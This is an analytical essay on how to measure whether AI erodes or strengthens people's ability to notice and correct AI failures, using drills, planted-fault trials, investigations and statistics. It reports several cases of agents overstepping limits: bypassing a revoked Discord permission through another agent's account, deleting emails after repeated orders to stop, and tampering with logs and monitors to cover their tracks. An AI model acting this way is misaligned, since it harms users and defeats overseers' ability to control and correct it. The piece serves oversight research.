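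Severity is a poor substitute for reversibility because even slight harm can be impossible to undo. Профиль describes an AI agent in Australia that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list to make room for its owner. The agent apologised but couldn't put the person back. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix et al., 2025) proposes a persistence scale that would capture this irreversibility if reviewers scored it separately from severity.

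Reviewers also need a way to record that they don't know whether a failure damaged the means of correction. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, argues that when evidence is missing or unreliable, an organisation should treat its control of a system as unverified. Suppose reviewers examine 100 serious incidents and find that 6 damaged the means of correction, 74 didn't, and 20 left too little evidence to tell. The share that damaged the means of correction is then between 6% and 26%. Leaving out the 20 unclear cases would give 7.5%, which could be far too low if the records are missing because the failures destroyed them.

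Small changes in the share of serious incidents that disable correction will be hard to see. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, reviewers would need about 430 serious incidents in each of the two periods they compare. They would also have to keep monitoring constant, or at least record how it changed.

Language models could help sort the incidents. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight models with expert reviewers. But if a company used its own model to classify its incidents, the model might have the same fault that caused them.

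### How long failures go unnoticed

If AI makes failures harder to see, the delay between the start of a failure and its detection should grow as systems become more capable. AISI concluded in a May report, drawing on interviews with 25 experts, that current oversight "rests on foundations that are likely to erode" unless somebody intervenes, according to Eurasia Review. Data on delays would help test this prediction.

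Researchers would first have to agree on when a failure starts. OpenAI took 11 days to connect its agents with the Hugging Face intrusion, counting from the first recovered action, or about ten weeks, counting from the first note on the message board.

Delays in noticing recent failures also tend to look too short. A study that ended in December 2026 would include a failure that began that January and went unnoticed for 200 days, but would miss one that began in October and went unnoticed for just as long. Researchers can reduce this bias by giving every group of failures the same follow-up period, for example by counting only those that someone noticed within 90 days. But they would still know nothing about failures that nobody ever noticed.

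The average delay matters less than whether people notice in time to prevent permanent damage. Eurasia Review proposes timing the whole response, from detection to confirmation that the intervention worked, and warns against averages that hide occasional dangerous delays. If 95 failures take an hour to stop and five take a month, the median is an hour, but the five slow ones may well be those that reach the backups.

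### Trials with planted faults

Planted faults avoid some of these problems because the organisers know how many there are and when each began. The auditing games described earlier already work this way. To find out how much AI helps, a trial would need to compare investigators who have AI with investigators who don't:

1. The organisers plant faults in copies of working systems and leave some copies sound.
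2. Half of the faults also damage something investigators rely on, for example by deleting log entries or silencing an alarm.
3. The organisers draw lots to decide which teams may use AI, and give every team the same amount of time.
4. They record which faults each team finds, whether it identifies the cause, how long a safe repair takes, and how often it reports a fault in a sound system.

If unaided teams find 50% of the faults and assisted teams find 70%, about 90 investigations in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It is more important to compare the two kinds of fault, because AI might help a great deal when the logs are intact but hardly at all when they aren't, and an overall average would hide this.

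A third group of teams could use an assistant built on the same model as the faulty system. If these teams did worse than those with an unrelated assistant, that would be direct evidence of shared blind spots.

The teams working without AI also need to be in practice. If they normally rely on AI and have lost some skill, the assisted teams will look better partly because AI has made the others worse. Planted faults may also differ from natural ones, so the trial would measure the difference between the groups more reliably than either group's success rate in ordinary work.

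### Drills without the AI

Trials like these test detection, attribution and part of remedy, but an institution also needs to know whether it can withdraw a system and keep working. It can find out by running drills in which someone revokes the AI's authority during normal operations and staff must keep essential services going without the AI until they can safely restore it.

Eurasia Review gives a hypothetical example of how such a withdrawal could fail. An operator suspends a military logistics system's authority to redirect shipments, and the screen confirms the order. But an agent to which the system had delegated part of the work keeps issuing changes through a separate service. A drill should therefore count as a success only if every delegated process stops and records outside the AI's control confirm it.

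Something similar has already happened on a small scale. In one case that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected, an operator revoked an agent's access to the chat service Discord, and the agent took over another agent's account to keep posting. In another, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop.

The drill must also leave staff without any AI system for a week. Switching to another system, as the Pentagon did, doesn't show whether they would cope with none.

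A run of successful drills limits how high the failure rate is likely to be. If each drill has a chance *p* of failing, independently of the others, the chance that 60 in a row succeed is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%, so an institution with 60 straight successes can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 5%. A single failure in the 60 would raise that limit to just under 8%, and lowering it to 1% would take 299 successes in a row.

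A hospital that ran one drill a month would need five years to complete 60, and its AI system would probably change several times in that period. Eurasia Review recommends a new assessment after any new model, tool or permission, which could mean restarting the count. Hospitals could reach 60 sooner by pooling their results, but only if their systems and staffing were similar.

The limit applies only to conditions like those in the drills. Sixty successes on weekday mornings, with advance notice and a cooperative AI system, provide little evidence about a Saturday night and almost none about a system that resists withdrawal.

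### Investigations with full access

Drills and trials can show that something failed without explaining why a model behaved as it did. In July, METR proposed independent investigations of the most serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents at major developers acted against their users' intentions, and in some of these the agents tried to cover their tracks.

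METR wants investigators to establish which models took part, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived people or colluded. Investigators would also examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, then try to trace the behaviour to particular training and check whether the developer's planned fix addressed the cause.

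A full investigation of an incident requires much more than reading transcripts. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, recreate the situation, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they would also retrain a model without some of the data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing the basic facts earlier.

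OpenAI later gave METR and Redwood Research less access than this. Redwood calls the transcripts they received an excellent precedent, but the investigators couldn't run the research model most involved or study the effects of training. They could therefore describe what the agents had done much better than they could predict whether the next model would do the same.

The most useful evidence about correction would show whether a model's tampering with records or monitors comes from a narrow mistake or a wider tendency. If removing one faulty training task ended the tampering and it didn't return in more capable models, that would favour the optimistic view. If it kept returning after each repair, that would strongly support the pessimistic view.

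### Estimating failures that nobody found

Researchers can sometimes estimate how many failures they have missed by comparing two independent ways of finding them. Biologists use the same method to count fish. For example, a company's monitors might find 60 failures in a year while its customers report 40, with 24 appearing on both lists.

The customers found 24 of the company's 60, or 40%. If they also found 40% of all failures, their 40 reports imply a total of

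60 × 40 / 24 = 100

The two lists contain 76 different failures (60 + 40 − 24). The estimated total is 100, so an estimated 24 remain unseen. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the true total anywhere from roughly 80 to 120.

The method assumes that a failure on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. If the company got some of its cases from customers, the overlap would be too large and the estimate too low. With 30 failures in common, the estimate would be only 80. If the monitors and the customers tend to find different kinds of failure, the estimate will be too high. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of their cases. Putting those two lists into the formula would give a very large total, mostly because the database relies on the news and their list relies on posts from programmers.

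Disabling failures cause a more serious error. Suppose another 20 failures erased the evidence that both the monitors and the customers rely on. Neither list includes them, so the estimate remains 100 although the true total is 120. The estimate therefore leaves out the failures that matter most to this question, and the other results may look precise enough that readers overlook the omission.

A third source that doesn't depend on the same evidence would help, such as network records that a cloud provider might keep and that an agent inside the company couldn't alter. If these records showed many failures missing from both other lists, researchers would know that the original estimate was too low.

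### Results that would favour each view

| Evidence | Favours the view that AI disables correction | Favours the view that AI strengthens it |
|---|---|---|
| What failures damaged | The disabling share and the number of disabling failures rise with capability, under constant monitoring | Both fall or stay level as capability rises |
| Time to detection | More capable systems' failures go unnoticed for longer, often until the damage is permanent | Delays shrink, including the longest ones |
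| Planted faults | AI gives little help with faults that damage records, or makes investigators worse at finding them | AI helps with both kinds of fault without many more false alarms |
| Drills | Staff fail more often as their institution relies more on AI | Staff keep succeeding in surprise drills after years of reliance |
| Full investigations | Tampering returns in later models after repairs | Developers find the cause, and the repair lasts |
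| Independent lists | A separate source reveals many disabling failures that the others missed | A separate source reveals few |

The results could easily be mixed. If AI prevented many ordinary failures but left disabling ones as common as before, pessimists could point to the larger share of failures that are disabling, and optimists to the lower total. The two sides should therefore agree in advance whether they are arguing about that share or the total number of failures.

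Each side should also commit to a prediction before a new model comes out. Otherwise, if detected tampering rises, one side could cite it as proof of growing danger and the other as proof of better monitoring.

### Claims about far more capable systems

None of these measurements can show whether a system able to overpower people would do so. A good record would be consistent with both the theory that the system was safe and Yudkowsky and Soares's theory that it was waiting until it could win. Tests can show whether current models behave differently when they think someone is watching, which is relevant, but these models aren't able to overpower people.

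The hope that each system will help people align the next can also be tested only in part. Researchers can test whether one model safely helps train a slightly better one, as in the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5. Success makes the next step more plausible, but it can't show that the method will keep working once people can no longer check the results.

Researchers also cannot observe whether a failure would be permanent. They could measure whether AI helps a government survive protests this year, but not whether the regime would last a thousand years. No one can yet observe how a government treats citizens whose labour it no longer needs, because every large economy still depends on human workers. Early changes in bargaining power or public spending would offer some evidence about how such a government would act, but would not settle the question.

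Years without a catastrophe are only limited evidence that the risk is low. If the risk of a failure that ended all correction were 5% a year, the chance of going ten years without one would still be about 60%. AI systems would also change greatly over those ten years, so we might learn little about the later ones from even a hundred years without a catastrophe using the earlier ones.
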